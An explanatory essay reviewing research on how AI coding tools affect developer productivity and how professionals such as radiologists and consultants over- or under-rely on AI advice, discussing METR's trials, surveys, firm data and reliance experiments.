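In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

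1. Each developer listed real issues in the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than about two hours.
2. The developer predicted how long each issue would take with AI and how long it would take without.
3. The computer equivalent of a coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and reported the time it took, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

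On issues where the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time. On the other issues, they could not use generative AI.

The predictions also gave METR a way to allow for difficulty. If *T* is the time an issue took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *AI* is 1 when the coin flip allowed AI and 0 otherwise, METR fitted

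log *T* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* × log *F*

and converted *β* into a percentage change in time. This made quite a difference. In the raw averages, the 136 issues with AI took 34% longer than the 110 without, but they also happened to be slightly harder. After the adjustment they took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%.

The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. METR also gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict the result, paying them more for accurate answers. The experts' predictions were less accurate than the developers'. For an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI, the answers correspond to the following times.

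| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (102 to 139) |

The trial is better evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, and one alternative method, which treats the 16 developers as a sample from a larger population, gives a somewhat wider interval. But even if AI added only 2% to their time, their estimate afterwards would still have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

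The developers had a fair idea of which issues would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times on issues done with AI and 0.59 on those done without it. METR found the slowdown in working times that the developers had reported themselves.

The developers did each issue only once, so they couldn't compare how long the same issue took with and without AI. The average developer completed about 15 issues, roughly eight with AI and seven without, and some took minutes while others took hours. With so few issues and such varied times, a 19% difference would be very hard to notice without calculating it. This explains why the developers could be wrong, but not why their errors favoured AI. Perhaps they mistook ease for speed. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference in effort. After the study, 69% kept using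 Cursor, which suggests that they found it useful in some way, even if it didn't save them time.

### Familiar code, unfamiliar tools and old models

METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the rest. Most of this evidence comes from comparing small subsets of the issues, so METR calls it speculative.

One of the better-supported explanations is that these developers knew their code too well for AI to add much. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of issue they had the most experience with. A developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project, thought AI had saved three hours. Another said that an agent had no chance of beating the maintainer of a specialised part of the code. The AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over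 years, such as which odd-looking line was kept for old users. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

The result should therefore not carry over to people starting small projects or working in unfamiliar code. It is also unusual, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says productivity gains usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments. Many of the controlled studies use simpler work, though. Becker and colleagues point to one in which AI made people 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the model's training data.

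The slowdown was about the same for the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before as for the rest, and it didn't shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This weakens the common objection that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. In the original analysis, the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that experience helps. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had more than 100 hours before the study began. AI had slowed that developer down, and including them brings the estimated speedup for the experienced group to roughly zero. Very skilled users may still gain a lot, but the trial included only two developers with this much experience.

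Developers may also have been slower with AI because they did more work on each issue. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time when they had AI, though that difference could well be chance (*p* = 0.16). But those who said their issues had grown in this way slowed down less than the others, and we would expect the opposite if extra work were the cause. Misreported times are unlikely to be the cause either. On the issues where METR could compare the two, the slowdown was 25% based on screen recordings and 24% based on developers' reports.

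A much stronger objection is that the trial tested old tools. The developers completed most of the issues in February and March 2025, and METR said at the time that better models might well speed up the same people on the same projects. By the end of 2026, the trial is poor evidence of whether AI slows experienced developers down. It is more useful as evidence of how well people judge AI's effect on their own work, because that ability may not have improved as the models did.

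### Misjudging time on small tasks

People doing mentally simple tasks make the same error as programmers with complicated projects. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that a task would take them 43.3 seconds with AI, but it took 86.2. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds, longer than they had expected the whole task to take. Across all the tasks, AI did not significantly reduce the time taken. In this experiment, most of the error was in the predicted time with AI, and people seem to have overlooked the time needed to write the prompt and read the answer. The tasks took only a minute or two, so this overhead was a large part of the total. It would matter far less on a job that an agent finishes overnight.

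Even an accurate clock can overstate the time saved, because it may stop too early. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes some apparent savings as time moved "from me to whoever finds my mistake", and models a worker who decides how long to check AI output. Someone who over-trusts the AI by a factor *m* checks too little and looks faster, but once the model counts the cost of the defects that get through, that person loses

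*κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. If *κ* is 10 minutes, over-trusting by a factor of two costs about 3 minutes, and over-trusting by a factor of five costs about 24. A mild excess of trust does little harm in this model, while a large one is expensive and still looks like speed. METR's trial partly guarded against this by counting the time developers spent on a reviewer's corrections. That came to 15 minutes per issue with AI and 9 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Defects that surfaced months later would not appear in the figures.

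### The follow-up of February 2026

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved on to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 it reported results from 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, who came from a wider range of projects, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

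Both intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear speedup. The evidence that something changed between the trials is stronger. If nothing had changed, and the two estimates were independent, a swing from 19% longer to 18% shorter would arise by chance roughly one time in forty. But METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to AI's effect because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

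Random assignment makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but only among the tasks that developers submit. Their choice of which tasks to submit can therefore shift the result.

1. A developer has ten tasks that average an hour each by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and two thirds on the other four. If she used it on everything, she would spend 422 minutes instead of 600, a saving of about 30%.
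2. She can't face doing those four by hand, so she doesn't submit them. The trial now covers only the other six, and the measured saving falls to 5%.
3. A colleague saves 50% on everything and refuses to take part, because the coin flip would take AI away for half of the work. The true average for the two of them is 40%, and the trial still gives 5%.
4. Of her six submitted tasks, she does three with AI, which take 57 minutes on average. The three without AI would take 50, 50 and 80 minutes, but she gives up on the long one. The average without AI drops to 50 minutes, and AI now appears to make her 14% slower.

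Nobody in this example misreports a time or cheats on the coin flip. Adjusting for forecast difficulty, as the 2025 trial did, would help with the fourth step if she had known in advance that the task would be long. It can't help if the task turned out harder than she expected, and it can't correct for tasks and people that never enter the trial.

METR saw all of these things happen. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

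METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the real speedup. That seems right, but it is hard to say how much larger the real speedup is. METR's information about the missing tasks comes mostly from how much time developers expected AI to save on them, and in the first trial developers expected AI to save time when it actually slowed them down. A developer who expects to finish a 20-hour job in 2 hours is unlikely to be completely mistaken, but she could still be wrong by several hours, and nobody measured the missing tasks to check.

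Agents also make it harder to define how long a task took. Suppose a developer gives a task to an agent, works on something else for an hour and comes back to check the result. If she logs the whole hour, the agent looks slow. If she logs only the ten minutes she spent on the task, the agent looks very fast, even if switching between tasks hurt her other work. Several developers told METR that they found it difficult to log their time for this reason. Some also said that the finished work sometimes differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

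These problems will probably get worse as the tools improve, because developers will be less willing to give them up for half their work. METR has suggested running shorter experiments with higher pay, and assigning tasks instead of letting developers choose them. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Even a flawless version of the second trial would have measured the tools of late 2025 and early 2026, and much better ones have come out since.

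### Speed and value

A survey avoids the problem of refusal, since nobody has to give up AI to answer it. But it relies on people's own judgement of how much AI helps them, which the 2025 trial called into question. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers.

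METR asked people separately how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. For speed, it asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. For value, it asked three questions about how much more useful AI made their work to them, their team or their leadership. One asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

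These answers can all be true, because people use AI for things they would otherwise not have done. One of METR's examples is an academic who spends 4 hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she works 40 hours that week and spends the other 36 on research that AI doesn't speed up, the same tasks would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report that AI made her 3.9 times as fast. Yet she did slightly less research than usual, because she spent time on a website she would not otherwise have made.

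Her choices put limits on what the website is worth. She preferred it to 4 more hours of research, so it must be worth at least that much to her. She would never have spent 120 hours building it by hand, so it is worth less than 120 hours of research. The value of her week has therefore gone up by a factor of somewhere between 1 and 3.9, and probably by a factor near the bottom of that range. This is the reasoning behind an inequality that METR (2026) set out in a separate note, which holds under some simplifying assumptions:

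speedup on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speedup on new tasks

Old tasks are what a person would have done without AI, and new tasks are what she does now that she has it. Economists have the same difficulty measuring the cost of living, because the result depends on whether they price what people bought before or after prices changed. Cunningham (2025) shows how the choice between old and new tasks affects estimates that multiply AI's speedup on each task by the share of time spent on it. If people shift towards the tasks that AI has made faster, time shares from before AI understate the gain, and today's shares overstate it.

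Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* calls projects like the website "Cadillac tasks" and suggests that they may explain better than measurement error why large individual gains don't show up in economy-wide totals. They could explain some of it, but the gap between speed and value in METR's survey was smaller than METR had expected given how much time people can appear to save on a few such projects.

The value figures may still be too high. METR examined in detail the answers of seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more people's answers and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed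 or quantity more than in value.

Respondents also looked back to March 2025 and put the value of AI to their work at that time at a median of 1.3 times. The developers in the first trial had predicted a similar gain, since a 24% cut in time means working about 1.3 times as fast. METR was measuring a slowdown in that same month. The people and the work were different, so the survey respondents could have been right about themselves, but the similarity of their estimate to a prediction that proved wrong is some reason to doubt it. Agreement between their answers to different questions is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a person with one mistaken idea of how much AI helps would give consistent answers too.

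### Who answered, and why METR's staff gave the lowest estimates

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey. The other 98% may have been less interested in AI, too busy, or averse to surveys. METR paid about 70% of respondents an average of $200, which should have brought in some people without strong views. Even so, the survey's medians could differ noticeably from those for technical workers in general.

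METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR lists four possible reasons. Its staff know about the 2025 trial, and may have corrected their estimates towards the truth or corrected them too far. AI may also help less with their kind of work, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks where it would help them a lot. METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff are closer to the truth.

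Differences in response rates may also explain why METR's staff reported the lowest gains. METR says that its staff and their contacts were far more likely to answer than people it emailed. If enthusiasts were more willing than others to fill in a long questionnaire about AI, they would be overrepresented in the answers from outside METR, while the answers from inside would be closer to a cross-section. METR's staff could then report lower gains even if they had the same work and beliefs as everyone else in their field.

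The survey can't separate these explanations. Timing METR's staff and some outsiders on similar work would help, by showing whose estimates were more accurate. Until someone does this, the low figure is at most weak evidence that knowing about the bias reduces it.

### From one person's speed to an organisation's output

Records of work don't depend on people remembering or imagining anything. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026. Because firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes in output at firms that had just adopted it with changes at firms that hadn't yet.

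| Measure of coding | Change after adopting AI assistants | Change after adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | +5% | +23% |

All three increases were statistically significant for agents, but only the increase in commits was significant for assistants. Chen and Stratton also measured finished work by counting the issues and projects that firms completed. Both counts rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. These counts could miss a real gain if firms took on bigger issues, but Chen and Stratton found no sign that the issues had grown.

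Code review seems to limit the gains. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An engineer in such a firm could be right that she writes code faster, but if she concludes that the firm is getting more done, she is overlooking the extra time her colleagues spend reviewing it.

These are averages over whole firms, including people who barely used the tools, so the effect on a keen user should be larger. The comparison also assumes that early and late adopters would have developed similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopted AI depended largely on how long security and legal approval took. This is plausible, but a well-run firm might both get approval faster and grow faster. That would make AI look more effective than it is, so it couldn't explain why finished work hardly rose.

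*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern, with bigger numbers, among more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. With autocomplete and two kinds of agent together, commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. More new apps also appeared in the big app stores, but people didn't use new apps any more than before. Demirer told MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) that developers report doing "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". Some of these reports may well be accurate, even though releases rose by only 30%.

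The study has little information on the quality of the software and doesn't cover programs that companies write for internal use. People may also adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would inflate the effect, but Demirer and colleagues matched people on recent activity to limit this.

Some simple mathematics shows why a large speedup on one part of a job may do little for the whole. METR (2026) gives a formula for the overall gain *U* of a researcher who divides time between coding and other work:

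*U* = [*βg*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

Here *β* is the share of time spent on coding before AI, *g* is the speedup on coding, and *σ* describes how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Atlassian (2025), which makes the issue tracker Jira, puts the share of developers' time spent coding at only 16%. Demirer and colleagues estimate a *σ* of 0.25 for software, which means code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. Their estimate comes from a somewhat different model, so combining the numbers gives only a rough result. With these values, tripling the speed of coding raises total output by about 13%. Even if coding took no time at all, output would rise by only about 26%. An engineer who notices mainly the tripling will overestimate how much AI raises total output.

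Speeding up individual tasks can sometimes slow the overall work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models workflows in which AI makes tasks faster but some of the output comes back for rework, and compares the effect to a road that flows well until traffic passes a critical density. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, if a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, each pull request waits about four times as long as a review takes. If 23% more pull requests arrive, as in the firms with agents, the reviewer is busy 98% of the time and the wait grows to about 60 times the length of a review. Real teams would find another reviewer or start skimming, which has its own drawbacks, long before that.

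### Atlassian's fall in reported time savings

In Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), 68% of developers said AI saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later, the share who reported saving at least ten hours was 25% according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), or 26% according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The 2026 survey covered more than 1,100 developers and other specialists and over 400 managers. AI tools got much better between the two surveys, and 87% of the specialists agreed that AI helps them write and ship code faster.

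Review is an obvious possible cause here too. Inside IT reports that 65% of developers had extra work reviewing AI-generated code, which fits what Chen and Stratton found in the firms' records. It also reports that 72% agreed that software development had more friction than before AI. That 72% may include everyone who noticed no change, because InfoQ reports that 28% experienced noticeably less friction, and the two figures add up to exactly 100%.

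The drop is suspiciously large. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that in 2024 only 38% of developers said AI saved them any time, and that in 2025 99% did. It is hard to believe that real savings spread from a minority of developers to almost all of them in one year, and that most of the large savings disappeared in the next. Different people may have answered each time, or the wording may have changed. Developers may also be forgetting what the work was like before AI. Someone who has used agents every day for a year has little recent experience of doing the same work by hand, so she has less to compare against when she estimates the time saved.

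"Saving time" can also mean either spending less time on each task or having more free time. A developer who used to fix five bugs in a 40-hour week and now fixes ten spends half as long on each, but has no more free time. If her manager now expects ten, she won't feel that she has saved any time. She could truthfully have reported a large saving in 2025, when the extra speed was new, and none in 2026, even though AI helped her just as much in both years.

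## Whether professionals rely on AI in the right cases

Average time savings across many small decisions can hide bad ones. A doctor who is equally accurate with and without AI may be using it to correct some diagnoses while changing just as many from right to wrong. People over-rely on AI when they accept wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject correct output, and the same person can easily do both.

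### Measuring the two errors

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The informative cases are those where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Dropping a correct answer for the AI's wrong one is over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer when the AI's is correct is under-reliance.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about scans. The doctor gets 70 right on her own and the AI gets 80. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10, so only the AI is right on 20 and only the doctor is right on 10. Her final score depends on which answer she chooses in the 30 cases where they disagree.

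| What the doctor does when they disagree | Final score |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 75 |
| Always switches to the AI's answer | 80 |
| Switches on 60% of questions where the AI is right and 20% where it is wrong | 80 |
| Always knows which of them is right | 90 |

A doctor who is three times as likely to reject the AI's answer when it is wrong as when it is right has real judgement. But she does no better than someone who copies the AI if she catches 8 of its errors and also rejects 8 of its correct answers. She beats the AI only if the errors she catches outnumber the correct answers she rejects.

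This gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose the AI gets 95 questions right, and the doctor is right on only 3 of the questions it gets wrong. With the same habits, she now scores about 86, which is 16 points better than she would do alone but 9 points worse than the AI.

When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

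Someone who first guesses 140, sees advice of 160 and settles on 145 has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, so their weight on advice is 25%. This number measures how much people rely on advice, but not whether they rely on it in the right cases. Asking people for their own answer first may also change what they do, because they may want to defend that answer. Developers often have no answer of their own before they see an agent's code.

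### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known evidence of under-reliance is older than chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could bet on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates. In 15 practice cases, some people saw how their own forecasts turned out, some saw how the model's did, and some saw both, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more students.

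People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Pride can't fully explain this, because the effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts.

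The model in the first experiment wasn't very good, though. It missed by about 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the participants, and choosing it was worth only about 40 cents more. Anyone who expected a sophisticated model to be nearly perfect had reason to be disappointed. Two other experiments, on ranking US states by number of airline passengers, are better evidence because the model's errors were about half the size of people's. The effect looks smaller in these experiments, but it was clear in the larger one, which had 1,036 participants.

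Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They gave everyone the same advice and changed only the description of where it came from. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice that was one pound off, and guessed again. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. The results were similar for predicting song rankings (37% and 21%) and romantic attraction (38% and 26%). The 119 researchers in the field who tried to predict the attraction result expected, on average, that people would prefer the human advice.

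The two sets of results are mostly consistent, because Logg and colleagues tested people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had. People's choices also depend on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. In another of the 2019 experiments, 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

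Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data that other researchers had presented as evidence that patients always prefer a human. Patients preferred the human when the human and the AI had equally good records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it did better. This is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of people who watched a model beat them and still rejected it. Perhaps people find a summary of a good record more persuasive than watching the model make each mistake.

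Professionals may be harder to persuade than the public. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public on one weight estimate and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave less weight to advice than the public did, whatever its source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The accuracy result is weak because it rests on only three forecasts, and it is less reliable than the finding that professionals discount advice.

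Even people who favour algorithms may rely on them too little. In a further experiment, the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt its estimate almost entirely, but they moved only 34% of the way towards it. Both teams therefore found that people neglect good statistical advice, though they differ on whether knowing that it comes from a machine makes this worse.

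### Radiologists with AI predictions

Radiology is a better test of professional judgement, because radiologists work on real cases and other experts can grade their answers. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The results first came out in 2023 and the AI dates from 2019, so the experiment is a better guide to how doctors use AI predictions than to how accurate those predictions are now.

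Most of the radiologists read different patients' cases with and without AI. To see how the AI's predictions changed particular readings, the researchers had 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier readings. Another 35 read 50 cases first without AI and then with it. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, which is a sensible benchmark, though the specialists could be wrong.

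The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their assessments about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average, because gains in some cases roughly cancelled out losses in others. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was unsure. The predictions also made radiologists more accurate if they had been unsure and less accurate if they had been confident that a condition was absent.

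Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence. Odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Leaving out random error, the model is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

where the AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent, given what the radiologist already knows. Someone who combines the evidence perfectly has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so their *b* was below 1. If *d* is 1, this mistake alone can't make anyone worse off than having no AI, because she moves in the right direction but not far enough.

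Their other mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose half of all patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 70% because of a faint shadow. The AI also gives 70%, because of the same shadow. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies odds of 7 to 3 by 7/3 and ends up at 84%. But she has learned nothing new, so the right answer is still 70%. If she also gives the AI half the weight she thinks it deserves, she ends up at 78%. In this example, under-weighting the AI partly makes up for counting the shadow twice, so telling her to trust the AI more would make her less accurate.

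*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after seeing AI recommendations, also found that participants kept giving weight to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. The tendency to give AI too little weight is therefore not limited to one group of radiologists.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose confidence in their own diagnoses was better calibrated improved more with AI. A difference of one standard deviation in calibration went with 0.49 percentage points of extra improvement, which is nearly as large as the average improvement of 0.52 points across 15 kinds of finding. (The main results of Agarwal and colleagues cover only two.) People who know when they are likely to be wrong may also know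 when to follow the AI's advice. But the association is not statistically significant with a finer measure of calibration, or in some subsets of the radiologists, so it is only suggestive.

### What changes with practice

An experiment lasting a few sessions may miss what doctors learn from using a tool for years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blocked lung artery, usually caused by a clot. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

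The fall in disagreement could be an improvement, if the radiologists had been rejecting correct findings, or a sign that they had stopped looking carefully. Agreement rates alone can't show which. Patient mortality didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but mortality is only a rough measure of diagnostic mistakes. Each radiologist was also reading nearly twice as many scans a month by the end, so they may have had less attention for questioning the AI's findings.

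Follow-up scans suggest that radiologists were mistaken in many of the cases where they diagnosed an embolism against the AI's prediction. In 54% of the follow-up scans taken within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no embolism. However, treatment may have cleared some of the clots, and doctors don't choose patients for follow-up scans at random.

Some radiologists rejected half of the embolisms that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed enormously, these radiologists can't all have relied on the AI in the right cases.

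### Tasks that the AI gets wrong

The evidence of over-reliance is clearer for consultants than for radiologists. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4 (a model from 2023), or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. On 18 tasks that suited the model, those with AI completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without it.

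The researchers also chose one task that seemed to the consultants to be similar to the others but was beyond the model's ability. On that task, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. The drop was 19 percentage points according to MIT Sloan, and 19% according to the article's abstract. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute it to over-reliance on AI, and argue that the boundary between what the model could and couldn't do wasn't obvious even to people who knew the work well. They call this uneven boundary a "jagged technological frontier".

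The researchers chose a task to make the model fail, so the size of the drop doesn't show how often consultants run into such tasks. The consultants also didn't answer on their own before seeing the AI's answer, so the comparison doesn't show which of them would have been right without it. But they were randomly assigned to use AI or not, so the result is unlikely to come from weaker consultants choosing to use it. Today's models could probably do that task, but the same problem arises whenever people can't tell which tasks AI can do.

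*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem in programming. Its 47 participants worked on security-related tasks, some with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the AI less and worked harder on their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

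Codex is several generations old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how secure AI-written code is now. Programmers using newer models could easily have the same false confidence, because insecure code often runs well.

### When a person with AI does worse than the AI alone

These experiments use different benchmarks for success. A person with AI can do better than she would alone and still do worse than the AI alone, like the doctor who scores 86 when the AI scores 95. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and compared people using AI with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, though it did better than people without AI.

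People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is unsurprising, because a better AI is right in most disagreements, which gives a person more chances to reject a correct answer than to catch an error. People who are better at the task may also be better at spotting the AI's errors.

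The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations showed losses on decisions, such as classifying images, and did better on creating content, such as writing text, though few of the experiments covered creation. A person can keep the good parts of a draft and fix the rest, but has to either accept or reject a diagnosis. Programming involves both kinds of task, because a developer can edit an agent's code but must eventually decide whether it is safe to merge.

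Which comparison matters depends on whether an employer can let the AI decide alone. A hospital that legally can't should care whether its doctors do better with AI than without it. A software company that can let an agent merge minor changes unread should also ask whether human review improves on the agent's own decisions. As models improve, more tasks will fall into the group where people working with AI have done worse than the AI alone. Review can still be useful for these tasks, because an AI that is right more often can still make the more serious errors, and a simple accuracy score counts every error equally.

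### What developers look at when they accept code

*Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development* (Sabouri et al., 2025), which surveyed 29 developers and observed ten, found that developers most often judge AI-suggested code by whether they can follow it and whether it looks correct. The developers eventually kept only 52% of the suggestions they had originally accepted, so a tool's acceptance rate can greatly overstate how much of its code people end up relying on. Some of the discarded code may still have been useful as a starting point.

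Both factors are reasonable to consider but fallible. Developers can check code more easily when they understand it, but clear code can still be wrong. Rejecting an obscure suggestion can be sensible even if it is correct, when somebody will have to maintain the code.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, studied where such judgements come from. In the summer of 2022, they asked 17 developers at a large technology company to spend a week noting when an AI tool pleased, disappointed or surprised them, and then interviewed them. The developers were warier when more was at stake. One, for example, would trust the tool for a proof of concept but not in production. Checking the tool's output could also be slow, and one developer took half an hour to find an extra bracket.

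The developers had little reliable information about what the tool could do, so they generalised from their own experience. One was fairly sure that a tool that had done something ten times would do it again. Ten successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a tool that is right only 75% of the time still has about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right.

Another developer said that it took three good recommendations to build trust and one bad one to lose it. Wang and colleagues treat this as a bias, but three good recommendations may be too few to make up for a bad one. If a developer is trying to tell whether a tool is right 95% or 80% of the time, a success is only about 1.2 times as likely from the better tool, while a failure is four times as likely from the worse one. One failure should therefore cancel out about eight successes. The bigger problem was that after an unhelpful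 suggestion spanning several lines, the developer decided to stop reading suggestions of that kind, and so lost the chance to find out whether they had improved.

### What might improve reliance

Telling people how accurate the AI is doesn't seem to be enough to make them rely on it in the right cases. Agarwal and colleagues gave the radiologists in their experiment figures on the AI's performance, explained that it used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples and tested their understanding before they began. Only 16% of those surveyed at the end thought the AI was inaccurate. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy didn't make a significant difference. The radiologists' mistakes are therefore unlikely to be due to ignorance of the AI's record or lack of effort. Training people to notice when the AI is repeating evidence they have already used might do more, but the experiment didn't test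 that.

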